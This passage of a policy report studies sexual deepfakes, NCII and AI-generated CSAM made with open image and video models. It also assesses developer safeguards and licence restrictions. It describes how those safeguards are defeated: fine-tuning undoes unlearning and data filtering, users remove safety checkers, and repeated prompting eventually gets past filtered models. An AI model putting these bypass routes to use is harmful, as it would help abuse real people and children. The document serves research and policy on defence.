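About 72% of the requests that received a reply concerned non-celebrities, compared with 55.8% of all items on the board. Users who posted without a matching request therefore seem to have favoured celebrities, much as uploaders do on the hubs.

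Surveys of young people also suggest that private individuals are common targets. In one survey cited by Hawkins and colleagues, 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Such surveys do not show whether the images were made with open models or hosted nudification services.

### Which base models people use

The most used base models differ between the hubs and the board. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, early Stable Diffusion versions accounted for 22% of the models with a stated base, about the same share as Pony. Only Illustrious had a larger share. FLUX.1 had 8% and SDXL itself had 6%. Z-Image and Qwen-Image, both from Alibaba, together had about 4%. These shares cover every restricted use in the survey, including copyright infringement.

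*From Celebrities to Anyone* attributes about 42% of the images on the 4chan board with a wholly synthetic scene to SDXL and other Stable Diffusion models, and 15% to FLUX. Wan made 66.5% of the videos. Hunyuan, a model family from the Chinese company Tencent, was second with 7.3%.

These attributions depend on Hive's commercial detector. For each image, the detector ranks the models that might have made it, and the researchers accepted the top one. For videos, they ran it on five frames and took a majority vote. They cite evidence that the detector is good at telling AI images from photographs, but none that it names the right model. They also had to leave out 2,363 photographs of people who had been digitally undressed, because the detector often mistakes these for real pictures. The shares therefore exclude the form of nudification that most people have in mind.

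Two other findings make the attributions more plausible. Users on the board linked to 4,216 models, whose pages usually name the base model, and 36% of these were based on SDXL and 30% on FLUX. Three-quarters of the videos lasted between 5.06 and 8.06 seconds, and the lower figure is the length of the clips in Wan's official examples.

FLUX was much more prominent on the board than in the wider survey of hubs, probably because the board is about real people. Illustrious and Pony are best known for anime and cartoon characters, whereas FLUX produces convincing photographs. Hawkins and colleagues also found in 2024 that FLUX was associated with depictions of real people, who were reproduced by 29% of the FLUX models in their hand-checked sample and 7% of the Stable Diffusion models. By December 2024, 44% of the FLUX LoRAs on Civitai reproduced real people. Someone who studied only the most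 common base models on the hubs would therefore learn more about fictional sexual content than about NCII.

### Comparing the measurements

| Study | What the researchers counted | Where and when | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" | Civitai, to December 2024 | Models without the tag; what users made with them |
| Wagner and Cetinic | 40.6 million images; 33,804 real-person add-ons | Civitai, to January 2025 | Images that users did not post; models without the flag |
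| Wang and colleagues | 23,947 models advertised for restricted uses | Eight hubs, to May 2026 | Models with discreet descriptions; tools only for editing or video |
| *From Celebrities to Anyone* | 24,105 sexual images and videos | One 4chan board, January to March 2026 | Private groups; images from nudification services that users never posted |

The totals cannot be added together or used to show a trend, because some are counts of models, some of downloads and some of images. The number of models on a hub could fall while abuse rises, if people move from celebrity LoRAs to tools that need only one photograph.

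The studies agree more closely on supply, which a small number of people dominate. One account had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models on Civitai, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had uploaded only one. Wang and colleagues found 7,372 developers, 14 of whom were responsible for more than 100 models each. On 4chan, 61 named users posted 21% of the items, and one of them posted 780. Since about 91% of posts on that board are anonymous, the real concentration could be higher.

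They also agree that the targets are overwhelmingly women, at least among celebrities. *From Celebrities to Anyone* gives no breakdown by sex for the private people in its images.

### AI-generated CSAM

None of these four studies measures how much CSAM people make with open models. The best-known regular count comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), a British charity that finds child abuse material online and works to have it removed. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

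InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same figures, adds that they cover only still images, although the number of videos is also growing. A service for children who want sexual images of themselves taken down received 420 reports of pictures the children believed someone had faked or altered, already more than the 397 in all of 2025.

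The IWF's count includes only images its analysts found and confirmed, so it depends partly on where they looked. It does not separate images made with open models from those made with hosted services.

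## Can a developer release open weights that resist this use?

Open weights can resist this use only partly. A developer can release a model that draws sexual images badly or not at all, but no published method prevents people who have the weights from teaching the model to draw them. The developer can still affect how much skill, time and money this takes when selecting the training pictures, adjusting the trained model, packaging it with other software, and deciding whether to publish the weights.

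*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) proposed that adapting an open model to make CSAM should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch. Training the first versions of Stable Diffusion took tens of thousands of hours of processor time, while adapting one takes less than an hour on hardware that anyone can rent cheaply. No current safeguard comes close to meeting this standard, but one that falls short may still deter people with little skill or patience.

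### Filtering the training data

A developer can leave sexual pictures out of the training data. A classifier scores each picture for how likely it is to be sexual, and the developer discards those above a chosen threshold. A strict threshold also removes harmless pictures, such as photographs of swimmers, and a lenient one lets more nudity through. Filtering before training is useful because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

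Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1 on web pictures with little filtering. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it discarded pictures that a filter marked as adult. Users complained that the new model was poor at nudity, celebrities and artists' styles, and drew people badly. Stability AI acknowledged that the filter had removed many ordinary pictures of people, and relaxed it for version 2.1 the following month.

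*Video Deepfake Abuse* treats this episode as evidence that filtering works. It reports 37,075 models tagged as sexual on Civitai for Stable Diffusion 1, only 186 for Stable Diffusion 2, and 19,015 for SDXL, for which Stability AI seems to have relaxed its filtering. But people made few models of any kind from Stable Diffusion 2. The paper's ratios of sexual to other models imply about 76,000 non-sexual models for version 1 and about 930 for version 2. The number of sexual models therefore fell by a factor of about 200 and the number of other models by a factor of about 80, so the ratio of sexual to other models fell only by a factor of about two and a half.

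Filtering may also have caused some of the general decline, since one user quoted in the study said people had abandoned the model because it could not make sexual images. If so, filtering reduced misuse partly by making the model unpopular, which few developers would accept. Filtering also did not remove the ability completely, as Creţu and colleagues cite later studies in which Stable Diffusion 2 still produced explicit pictures.

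Stability AI filtered out explicit pictures again for Stable Diffusion 3. When it released the Medium version in June 2024, users posted generated pictures of people with fused or missing limbs, especially people lying down. Many blamed the filtering, arguing that a model needs nude bodies in its training data to learn anatomy. This is plausible but unproven, because other faults in training can also damage anatomy. Black Forest Labs also filters nudity out of its training data, yet its FLUX models draw people convincingly.

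A developer's report of filtering may reveal little, as Wan shows. Alibaba's technical report has one sentence on it, saying that the company scored all its training data for sexual content and filtered out what was inappropriate. It does not give the threshold or the amount removed, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that Alibaba did not reply to its request for details. Others soon adapted the model. In searches of Civitai and an archive of its models, Wan accounted for 62% of the results for sexual video models and 41% of the results for other video models. It also generated two-thirds of the videos in the 4chan study. Perhaps the filter was weak, or perhaps it worked and hobbyists then trained the model on sexual images themselves.

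### A controlled test of filtering

Creţu and colleagues tested filtering more directly by training pairs of small models from scratch, one on a full dataset and one on the same dataset with pictures of children removed. They removed children because a developer who wants to prevent sexual images of children must remove either children or sexual content from the data. Testing with abuse material would be illegal and unethical, so they measured how easily each model could draw a child wearing glasses.

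The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children, so filtering a collection of billions would leave millions undetected. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. Removing so many pictures made one model trained on the filtered data worse at drawing playgrounds.

The researchers then estimated how many attempts a user would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

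1 − (1 − r)^n

Resistance was measured as the smallest number of attempts that gives at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. The filtered models needed no more than 12 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of at least about 22% per attempt. Children in their pictures looked at least six years older on average. Further training removed most of the protection, and the number of attempts fell to about the same as for an unfiltered model.

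Creţu and colleagues also simulated a perfect filter by testing an early version of Stable Diffusion on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt produced the character, but after fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open ones.

That conclusion is slightly too strong, because someone who only types prompts into an open model faces the same obstacle as a user of a hosted one. The experiments also removed only one of the two relevant concepts, sexual content and children. A developer could filter out both, and an abuser would then have to restore both.

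Filtering looks somewhat more effective in research on language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that it can make open models more robust against misuse. But Casper and colleagues find that it works best for whole fields of technical knowledge, such as those relevant to biological weapons, and much less well for simple tendencies. Nudity is probably closer to a simple tendency, because suitable training pictures are easy to find and a model needs few of them.

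### The discovery of CSAM in LAION-5B

Developers can remove known CSAM by comparing each picture's digital fingerprint, called a hash, with a list kept by a child-protection organisation. This method cannot find images that nobody has reported.

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B in March 2022 as a list of more than five billion links to captioned web pictures, after trying to remove illegal content. In December 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University reported that the list still led to CSAM, including about a thousand images that child-protection specialists had confirmed. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it published a version with 2,236 suspect links removed.

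By then the original had been public for most of 29 months, and the correction could not change models that developers had already trained on the original. Removing CSAM from training data is necessary for the sake of the children in the images, but a model can still combine lawful pictures into abusive ones. Child-safety groups therefore also recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI have pledged to follow such recommendations.

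Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer has done any of this. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of image and video models commonly used for deepfakes. Only those for FLUX and Wan mentioned filtering for safety, in three sentences or fewer. The other developers may have taken measures they did not report, but outsiders cannot evaluate them. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, recommends legally requiring developers to disclose whether they filtered their training data for CSAM.

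### Removing a concept from a trained model

A developer can also try to suppress a concept after training, a technique called unlearning. In one common method, the developer trains the model to respond to the concept's name as it would to a neutral prompt. A request for a nude figure might then produce a clothed one. Unlearning takes far less computing than training a new model, but it can damage related abilities.

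Unlearning has become the main way to make open image models safer, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), but many studies have shown its weaknesses. It often weakens the link between a word and a visual concept without erasing the concept, so a little further training can restore the link. Casper and colleagues report that standard methods have consistently failed within dozens of training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights).

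Some researchers therefore train models to resist later fine-tuning. During training, they simulate a hostile fine-tune, measure how well it works, and adjust the weights to make the next one less effective. But a model prepared for one kind of attack may be vulnerable to another. Developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, but Casper and colleagues know of no method that has withstood more than several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers tested it. Methods that resist for longer tend to damage the model's general abilities.

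Most of that evidence comes from language models. For image models, *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites a 2025 method by Abdalla and colleagues that resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images while still letting the model learn from harmless ones. This is a real improvement, but Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Unlearning also cannot distinguish consensual images from abusive ones, because consent is not visible in a picture. A model that can undress a willing adult can do the same to someone who has not consented. A developer who wants to prevent NCII this way has to suppress nudity in general, or at least nudity in edited photographs, which also blocks lawful adult uses.

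One proposal tries to protect particular photographs instead. People can already use tools that subtly alter a picture before they post it, to disrupt later editing by AI. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) proposes that developers train open models to fail on pictures altered in this way. The model would have to work normally on all other pictures, support existing protection tools, and keep its resistance when someone modifies the weights. Existing methods have not met the last requirement. The approach would also not protect photographs posted without these changes, including most of those already online.

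### Safety checkers

A safety checker inspects finished pictures and does not change the model. It takes little computing power, although it sometimes blocks harmless pictures. It can be effective on a company's server, where the company controls the software and users cannot skip the check. But people who run the model on their own computers can remove the checker, and the model works just as well without it.

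Wang and colleagues surveyed models advertised for restricted uses and found that only 45 of 1,141 full checkpoints included Stable Diffusion's standard safety checker. Eight of those 45 came with instructions for turning it off. The checker is an optional part of one software library, and many of the models were probably made for other programs that never used it, so its absence doesn't show that someone deliberately removed it.

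Wang and colleagues therefore argue that hubs and other hosting companies should run their own filters on any model they offer through a web page or an API, which lets other software use the model. They found that two commercial API providers offered 3,930 of the surveyed models. Each provider could check every picture it generates, whatever safeguards the model's creator included. Black Forest Labs supplies filters with its open models, and some of its licences require users to run them, but it cannot tell whether someone running a model at home complies.

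### Testing before release

Black Forest Labs has published more about its safety testing than most developers of open image models. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that the company filters nudity and known CSAM out of its training data, then suppresses certain concepts through several rounds of fine-tuning. The company joined the Internet Watch Foundation in March 2025, which gave it access to child-protection tools (IWF, 2025).

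Before releasing its five FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to try to make them produce NCII and CSAM. The tests used about 3,800 prompts, some with text alone and some with photographs to alter, and human reviewers classified the results. The company reports that its fine-tuning reduced failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models, and that the FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open models, including recent ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

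These results suggest that the company's safeguards work against people who only type prompts or upload photographs. But the published chart shows failure rates only relative to the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. If that model failed half the time, a tenfold improvement would still leave a 5% failure rate, and by the formula above, a user would have a 95% chance of success within 59 attempts. If it failed 5% of the time, the same improvement would raise that to 598 attempts. A hosting company might notice either number of attempts, but someone running the model on a home computer could make them unmonitored.

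People usually make sexual models through fine-tuning or LoRAs. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the tests of its models did not measure how well the safeguards survive these methods. The company expects its models to be harder to adapt than others but offers no measurements.

Other developers report even less. *Video Deepfake Abuse* examined ten popular open video models and found no developer that had reported testing its model under hostile fine-tuning. Only two had reported any tests for sexual content, one of them in a brief email. Testing under hostile fine-tuning is possible, since OpenAI fine-tuned its open language model, gpt-oss, for harmful purposes before release and published a paper on it. For CSAM, *Evaluation without Generation* points out that it is unlawful to test whether a model can make the material by generating it. Researchers are looking for ways to assess a model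 without producing images, but most existing methods do not work well on models of this size.

### Withholding the weights

A developer can offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later, or never. This gives the developer time to see how people misuse the model while it can still change or withdraw it. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) announced early access to that model on 23 July, and *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced the release of a smaller version's weights on 15 October. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), published on 3 December, describes how the company offers its newest model through an API and lets companies license FLUX weights.

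This order may have had more to do with business than with safety. It also withholds few of the capabilities that matter for abuse. The smaller open model can edit photographs and combine up to ten reference images, and the release includes a version intended for fine-tuning.

Developers also have options between open and closed release. Some ask users to give contact details and agree to a set of rules before downloading a model. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that this records who obtained the model but cannot control what they do with it. A developer could instead keep part of the network on its own server, so that nobody could run the model without connecting to that server. Casper and colleagues note that this would slow down diffusion models especially, because the two parts would have to communicate at every denoising step. Such a model would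 no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, and its users would lose much of the privacy and independence that attract them to open models.

### Do developers' choices matter if any open model can be adapted?

*Video Deepfake Abuse* rejects the common "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that safeguards aren't worth the trouble because Stable Diffusion and Wan are already on many computers and someone will adapt whatever comes next. The paper argues that most sexual deepfakes come from a few models that were capable, openly released and poorly safeguarded. Developers who release such models can foresee the harm, and hubs that host sexual adaptations of them make it worse.

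Their case depends more on how much effort adaptation takes than on whether it is possible. Many makers of sexual deepfakes are teenagers with few technical skills, who may give up if a tool doesn't work immediately. The researchers compare this to online piracy. Anyone can still find pirated material with some persistence, but in one study they cite, removing links to it from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. They also argue that early choices last, because users build tools and communities around the first model that serves their purpose.

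The comparison with piracy is a better argument for action by hubs and search engines than for safeguards inside a model. Removing a link affects everyone who searches for it. A safeguard in the weights only delays the first person to get around it, and after that others can simply download an adapted model. Piracy also differs in that people can buy the films legally, whereas there is no lawful substitute for a sexual image of a classmate.

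The study's figures on video models don't show that safeguards explain which models people misuse. Wan's developers reported filtering, yet people used Wan disproportionately for sexual content. Mochi 1's developers reported no safeguards, but the model's share of sexual models on Civitai and the archive was only a twentieth of its share of other models. Quality, ease of use and the number of existing add-ons may matter more. The researchers acknowledge that developers disclose too little for anyone to link particular safeguards to later harm. The study also uses sexual content in general as a proxy for NCII and covers only English-language sites.

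Safeguards could still help even though people can adapt any open model, because people do not adapt all models equally and cannot use abilities that no open model yet has. Better safeguards on a new image model would do little to stop someone who is satisfied with SDXL. They could do more in video and photo editing, where each generation is noticeably more realistic and people have a reason to abandon the older, less protected models. Several leading developers would have to adopt these safeguards, because users can otherwise move to whichever new model has the fewest. Hubs would also have to remove the first successful adaptations before they spread.

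## What do model licences forbid, and how far can they be enforced?

Most developers that restrict the use of their open image models forbid illegal content, but few forbid sexual pictures of invented adults. Stability AI has forbidden such pictures since July 2025, though only for its newer models. A developer has a realistic chance of enforcing these rules against a company that offers the model as a service to the public, but almost no chance against an anonymous person running a copy at home.

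A licence sets the terms on which others may use, change and share a model. Some developers include clauses that forbid certain uses, called use restrictions, in the licence itself. Others list forbidden uses in a separate acceptable use policy, which the licence incorporates by reference.

### What the licences forbid

The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), a "responsible AI licence" (RAIL) from the research group that helped create the model. The licence does not forbid pornography or mention non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but users may not break any law, exploit or harm minors, or "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". A man who makes a nude picture of a colleague and shows it to nobody may not have harassed her in the ordinary sense, so whether he has breached the licence could depend on whether making the picture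 is illegal where he lives. The same may be true of sexual pictures of an invented child, because no actual minor appears in them.

Stability AI's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2023), the licence for SDXL, has the same restrictions but no longer requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Both licences are irrevocable, and anyone who shares the model or a fine-tune of it must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

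Stability AI (2024) wrote a Community License for its later models. The licence is free for people and organisations with annual revenue below $1 million. It incorporates the company's acceptable use policy "as may be updated from time to time", so anyone who downloads a model also accepts future changes to that policy.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* forbids unlawful content, and lists CSAM and NCII as examples. It also forbids violating rights of publicity, which let people control the use of their name and likeness. Lawful adult pictures are allowed. Users must either run content filters or review the model's output for unlawful content before they distribute or display it. Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* impose the same duty on paying customers. A hobbyist who never shares a picture could argue that they have nothing to review.

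According to Qwen, the team behind Alibaba's image model Qwen-Image, Alibaba licenses both that model and Wan under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no restrictions on use. VentureBeat's *Open source Qwen-Image-2512 launches to compete with Google's Nano Banana Pro* reports that a later version, Qwen-Image-2512, has the same licence. Black Forest Labs also chose Apache 2.0 for its smallest FLUX.2 models, which therefore lack the restrictions on its larger models.

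The download page for Wan-AI's model *Wan2.2-T2V-A14B* warns users not to share content that breaks the law or harms people. It refers them to the licence for "a complete list of restrictions", but the licence, Apache 2.0, contains no such list. Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, points out that model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, are not enforceable contracts, so the warning is probably not binding.

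Tencent (2025) does not mention pornography in its licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0, but forbids any use that violates the "social ethics and moral standards" of other countries. Some countries ban all pornography, so Tencent could treat this clause as a complete ban, but a user could argue that it is too vague to ban anything. The licence does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, where Tencent permits no use of the model.

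| Licence and example models | Lawful adult content | NCII | CSAM | Fine-tunes and LoRAs | Later changes | Duty to filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (Stable Diffusion 1) | Allowed | Not named; bans on harassment and illegal use may cover it | Bans exploiting or harming minors | Same restrictions apply | Irrevocable | None |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL++-M (SDXL) | Allowed | As above | As above | Same restrictions apply | Irrevocable | None |
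| Stability AI Community License and policy (Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, SDXL Turbo) | Bans content relating to sexual intercourse or sexual acts | Banned by name | Banned by name, with suggestive depictions of minors | Same restrictions apply | Stability AI can update the policy | None, but users may not bypass safeguards |
| FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1 (FLUX.2 [dev]) | Allowed | Banned by name | Banned by name | Same restrictions apply | Company can end the licence at any time | Filter or review output |
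| Apache 2.0 (Wan2.2, Qwen-Image) | Allowed | No rule | No rule | Makers may add their own terms | Irrevocable | None |
| Tencent Hunyuan Community License (Hunyuan Image 3.0) | Not named; vague clause on morals | Not named; bans on harassment and impersonation may cover it | Bans exploiting or harming minors | Same restrictions apply | Tencent can update the policy | None, but users may not bypass safeguards |

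Criminal law applies regardless of the licence. Making CSAM with Wan is the same offence as making it with FLUX, though only the FLUX user also breaches a licence.

### Which models does Stability AI's ban cover?

Stability AI's current *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in effect since 31 July 2025, bans non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), illegal pornography and "content relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence". The ban applies even to people who run the weights on their own computers under the company's research, Community or Enterprise licences.

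The wording leaves some doubt about whether ordinary nudity is forbidden. A nude figure standing in a room is not performing a sexual act, but the listed examples may not be the only things that count as sexually explicit. Taken literally, the words "relating to sexual intercourse" would also cover a diagram for a sex education class.

Stability AI's *Core Models* (2025) lists the models that the Community License covers. They include Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and SDXL Turbo, a faster variant of SDXL. The list does not include SDXL itself or the original Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 models. According to the page, unlisted models keep their own licences. In November 2026, SDXL was still absent from the shorter list in Stability AI's *Select a license*.

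SDXL is almost certainly outside the ban. Its licence never mentions the policy, and as of July 2024 the model's official page, Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-xl-base-1.0* (2023), still listed that licence, whose text had not changed since 26 July 2023. One sentence of the policy binds anyone who uses "any Stability AI Technology", which could be read to include SDXL. But the licence is irrevocable, so the company would struggle to add a new condition by updating a web page.

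The same is generally true of models descended from SDXL, including Illustrious and Pony. This exception is large, because those two were the base for more than half of the models that stated one in the survey by Wang and colleagues. Stability AI could not extend its ban on sexual content to the SDXL family, which people use most to make such content, and the ban covers models that they seldom use for this purpose.

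Some models derived from SDXL may still be subject to the ban. SDXL's licence lets the maker of a fine-tune add further terms, and Odyssey Labs' *OdysseyXL Community License* (2025) requires users of one such model to follow Stability AI's Community License. Stability AI's licence also covers anything derived from a listed model, so a merge of an SDXL fine-tune with SDXL Turbo would be subject to the ban. So would a LoRA for SDXL trained on pictures made with Stable Diffusion 3.5, because the licence covers models trained on a listed model's output, but an outsider could hardly tell which pictures had been used.

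### What happens when an anonymous user breaks the rules?

Someone who uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 at home to make a sexual picture of a colleague, then posts it anonymously on a message board, clearly breaches Stability AI's policy. But the company can't act on the breach unless it finds out about it.

Developers cannot see what a model generates on a home computer, so Stability AI could learn of the picture only after the user posted it. The company would then have to show which model made it, because different Stability AI models have different rules. Commercial software, such as the detector used in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, can only estimate this. Developers can also mark their models' output. The sample code for FLUX.2 [dev] adds a hidden watermark to each picture, but users can run the model with other software.

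Next, the company would have to identify the user. Some developers collect contact details before download. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, the model's official download page, requires people to share theirs and click "Agree" to the licence. But the licence allows others to pass the model on, and Unsloth's *FLUX.2-dev* offers an unmodified copy with no such requirement. Even a complete list of downloaders would not show which of them made a particular picture. The company would probably need a court to order the message board to hand over the user's internet address, and then order the internet provider to match it to a customer. Neither order would help if the user had hidden the address.

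Even if the company found the user, it would need a legal basis for its claim. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, examine the possible bases under American law and doubt that any is reliable.

One basis for enforcing a licence is copyright. If copyright covers a model's weights, a person who uses them outside the licence's terms may be infringing it, even without having agreed to the licence. But Henderson and Lemley think that weights are probably not protected, because copyright does not cover purely functional things and a court could see weights as numbers that make a machine work. The developer would then have no copyright in the weights to license.

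A licence may also be enforceable as a contract, which does not depend on copyright but binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who clicked "Agree" on an official page has probably made a contract. Stability AI's licence treats any use of the model as acceptance, but a person who copied the file from a friend may never have seen the terms. Even a clear agreement might not be enforceable, because federal copyright law overrides some claims under state law, and some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright does not protect. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be more willing to enforce rules against harmful use than rules against building competing models, but consider both uncertain.

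This uncertainty could make Tencent's exclusion of some countries counterproductive. A user in London has no permission to run Hunyuan Image 3.0, but arguably has no contract with Tencent either. If copyright does not cover the weights, Tencent may have no claim against that user.

The colleague in the picture has the best reason to sue, but she has no contract with the user, and the FLUX licence states that it gives no rights to third parties. She may instead have a claim under privacy law or a law on NCII. The developer could sue as a party to the contract, but it has lost little or no money, and a lawsuit would publicise what people can do with its model. For the first Stable Diffusion, it is unclear who should sue. The copyright notice lists two researchers, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, along with unnamed contributors, and the definition of "licensor" could include anyone who distributes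 the model.

A developer that won would have few useful remedies. Under the Community License, a user whose licence has ended must delete the model, but Stability AI could not easily check a home computer. The company can also suspend access to its own services, but this would not affect someone who does not use them. The OpenRAIL licences reserve a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the developer has no means of doing so when the weights are on a private disk. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate the developer's own loss, not the victim's. Developers also disclaim ownership of the pictures that users make, so they could not use copyright to have this one removed.

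The user may also live in another country. California law governs the Community License and Delaware law governs the FLUX licence, while Tencent requires disputes to go to courts in Hong Kong. The OpenRAIL licences do not specify a governing law or a court. Even with a judgment from the right court, a developer would usually need courts where the user lives to help enforce it.

Henderson and Lemley reported in December 2024 that no developer had yet sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its use restrictions, though some had suspended accounts. They did not think cost explained this, since many of the companies are very large and some lawyers would probably take the worst cases for free. They described NCII made with Stable Diffusion as a perfect test case that nobody had brought. In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open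 models to make NCII, relying on California's law against unfair business practices. A public authority can bring such a case without owning the model or having a contract with anyone.

Lawful adult content is even harder to police through a licence. A picture of two invented adults has no victim to report it, and prosecutors are usually not interested in it. Stability AI's policy may be the only rule against it, and only Stability AI has a reason to enforce that rule.

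### Restrictions often disappear as models are passed on

Many users never receive the original terms. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 routes from a training dataset on Hugging Face, through a model, to an application on the software site GitHub, and recorded the licence label at each stage. Licences written for AI models, such as OpenRAIL, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. In 77.9% of those steps, the application had a permissive licence, which allows almost any use. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used one popular code-writing model, 314 had dropped the model's AI-specific licence.

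An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), found even lower compliance, with 0.4% of code repositories meeting the obligations of the AI licences on the models they used. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to move from commercial terms towards more permissive ones as people fine-tune one another's models.

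These studies measure how often licence labels are lost, not how often models are misused. An application that drops an OpenRAIL label may still use the model harmlessly, for example to sort photographs. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and Jewitt and colleagues studied only popular models among these. The results may differ for LoRAs that hobbyists share, though there is little reason to expect hobbyists to keep better records.

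A lost label also weakens the developer's legal position. Someone who receives a model under a permissive label has probably never agreed to the original restrictions, so the developer would have to rely on copyright. Whoever removed the restrictions may have breached the licence, but may be as hard to find as the final user. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) argues that developers need software to track whether people adopt and follow such restrictions. This software could find missing labels on public sites, but would not show what people do on their own computers.

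### Companies with something to lose

A company that offers a model to the public is much easier to hold to a licence, because anyone can visit its website and see what it allows. It has a name and an address, and it usually needs the goodwill of payment firms, investors and suppliers. If its revenue exceeds $1 million a year, it also needs a separate agreement with Stability AI to use the newer models, and a threat to end that agreement could influence it more than a lawsuit.

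Civitai's response to the new policy is the clearest example. Its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), dated 29 July, announced that the company would withdraw Stability AI's core models from its image generator the next day "in order to remain compliant". Civitai also withdrew 563 LoRAs, merges and other models based on them. It removed every picture rated R or above that users had made with these models, fewer than 6,000, gave uploaders seven days to save copies, and banned new pictures of this kind.

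Civitai therefore changed its service without a lawsuit and before the policy took effect. But it gave up little by complying. The site had more than 40 million pictures by January 2025, so the removals affected fewer than one in 6,000 of them, and Civitai said that people had made very limited use of the 563 models. It exempted Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and models derived from SDXL, so people could still use them for sexual content. A ban that covered SDXL would have tested Civitai's willingness to comply far more.

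The withdrawn models also remained available for download, so a user who wanted to make sexual pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 could no longer do it through a convenient web page but could still run the model at home. Someone without a suitable computer would have had to find another service or model.

Black Forest Labs also concentrates on businesses. It sends takedown requests to websites and services that misuse its models, and asks for further action if they do not respond. Its description of FLUX.2 [dev] says it may contact known operators at random to check that they filter or review their output. Such a check could catch a company that did not know about the duty or skipped filters to save money, but it would not find an operator who uses a false name. The company has not published enough about its takedown requests to show how often they succeed.

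The distinction between companies and individuals is therefore only rough. Some nudification services are businesses with many customers, yet their owners hide their identities and expect the services to be shut down. A large company with lawyers and a public reputation is easier to influence, but also less likely to offer such a service.

### Are use restrictions worth having?

Klyman argues that a clear use policy can discourage misuse even without enforcement, because most people and companies are not bad actors. This is plausible for a business that wants to know what its supplier allows, but less convincing for someone who already intends to make NCII and knows it is wrong. Klyman did not measure the effect, and it would be hard to separate from that of the criminal law.

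A licence can also give a hub a reason to remove a model. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, describe how hubs have begun to use licences as a standard for moderation. Deciding whether a model is harmful involves an awkward argument about what people might do with it. If the uploader has breached the base model's licence, the hub can remove the model for that reason instead. This only works if the base model has a licence that forbids the use in question. A hub cannot cite Apache 2.0 as a reason to remove a sexual fine-tune of Wan, although it can apply its own rules. Gorwa and Veale also doubt that moderation through licences can last.

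Developers also have a self-interested reason to restrict use, since a written ban helps them argue that they are not responsible for what users do. The FLUX licence also requires users to cover the company's costs if their use of the model leads to a legal claim against the company. Such terms can protect a developer even if it never enforces them.

Critics worry about that protection because a written ban alone can suggest that a developer has dealt with a problem. When the US government asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta pointed to the acceptable use policy for its Llama 2 language model. California's AI Transparency Act, as passed that year, requires a developer to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. Henderson and Lemley warn policymakers not to rely on licence terms before courts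 have tested them. Klyman notes that only three of ten leading developers assessed in 2023 disclosed how they enforced their policies.

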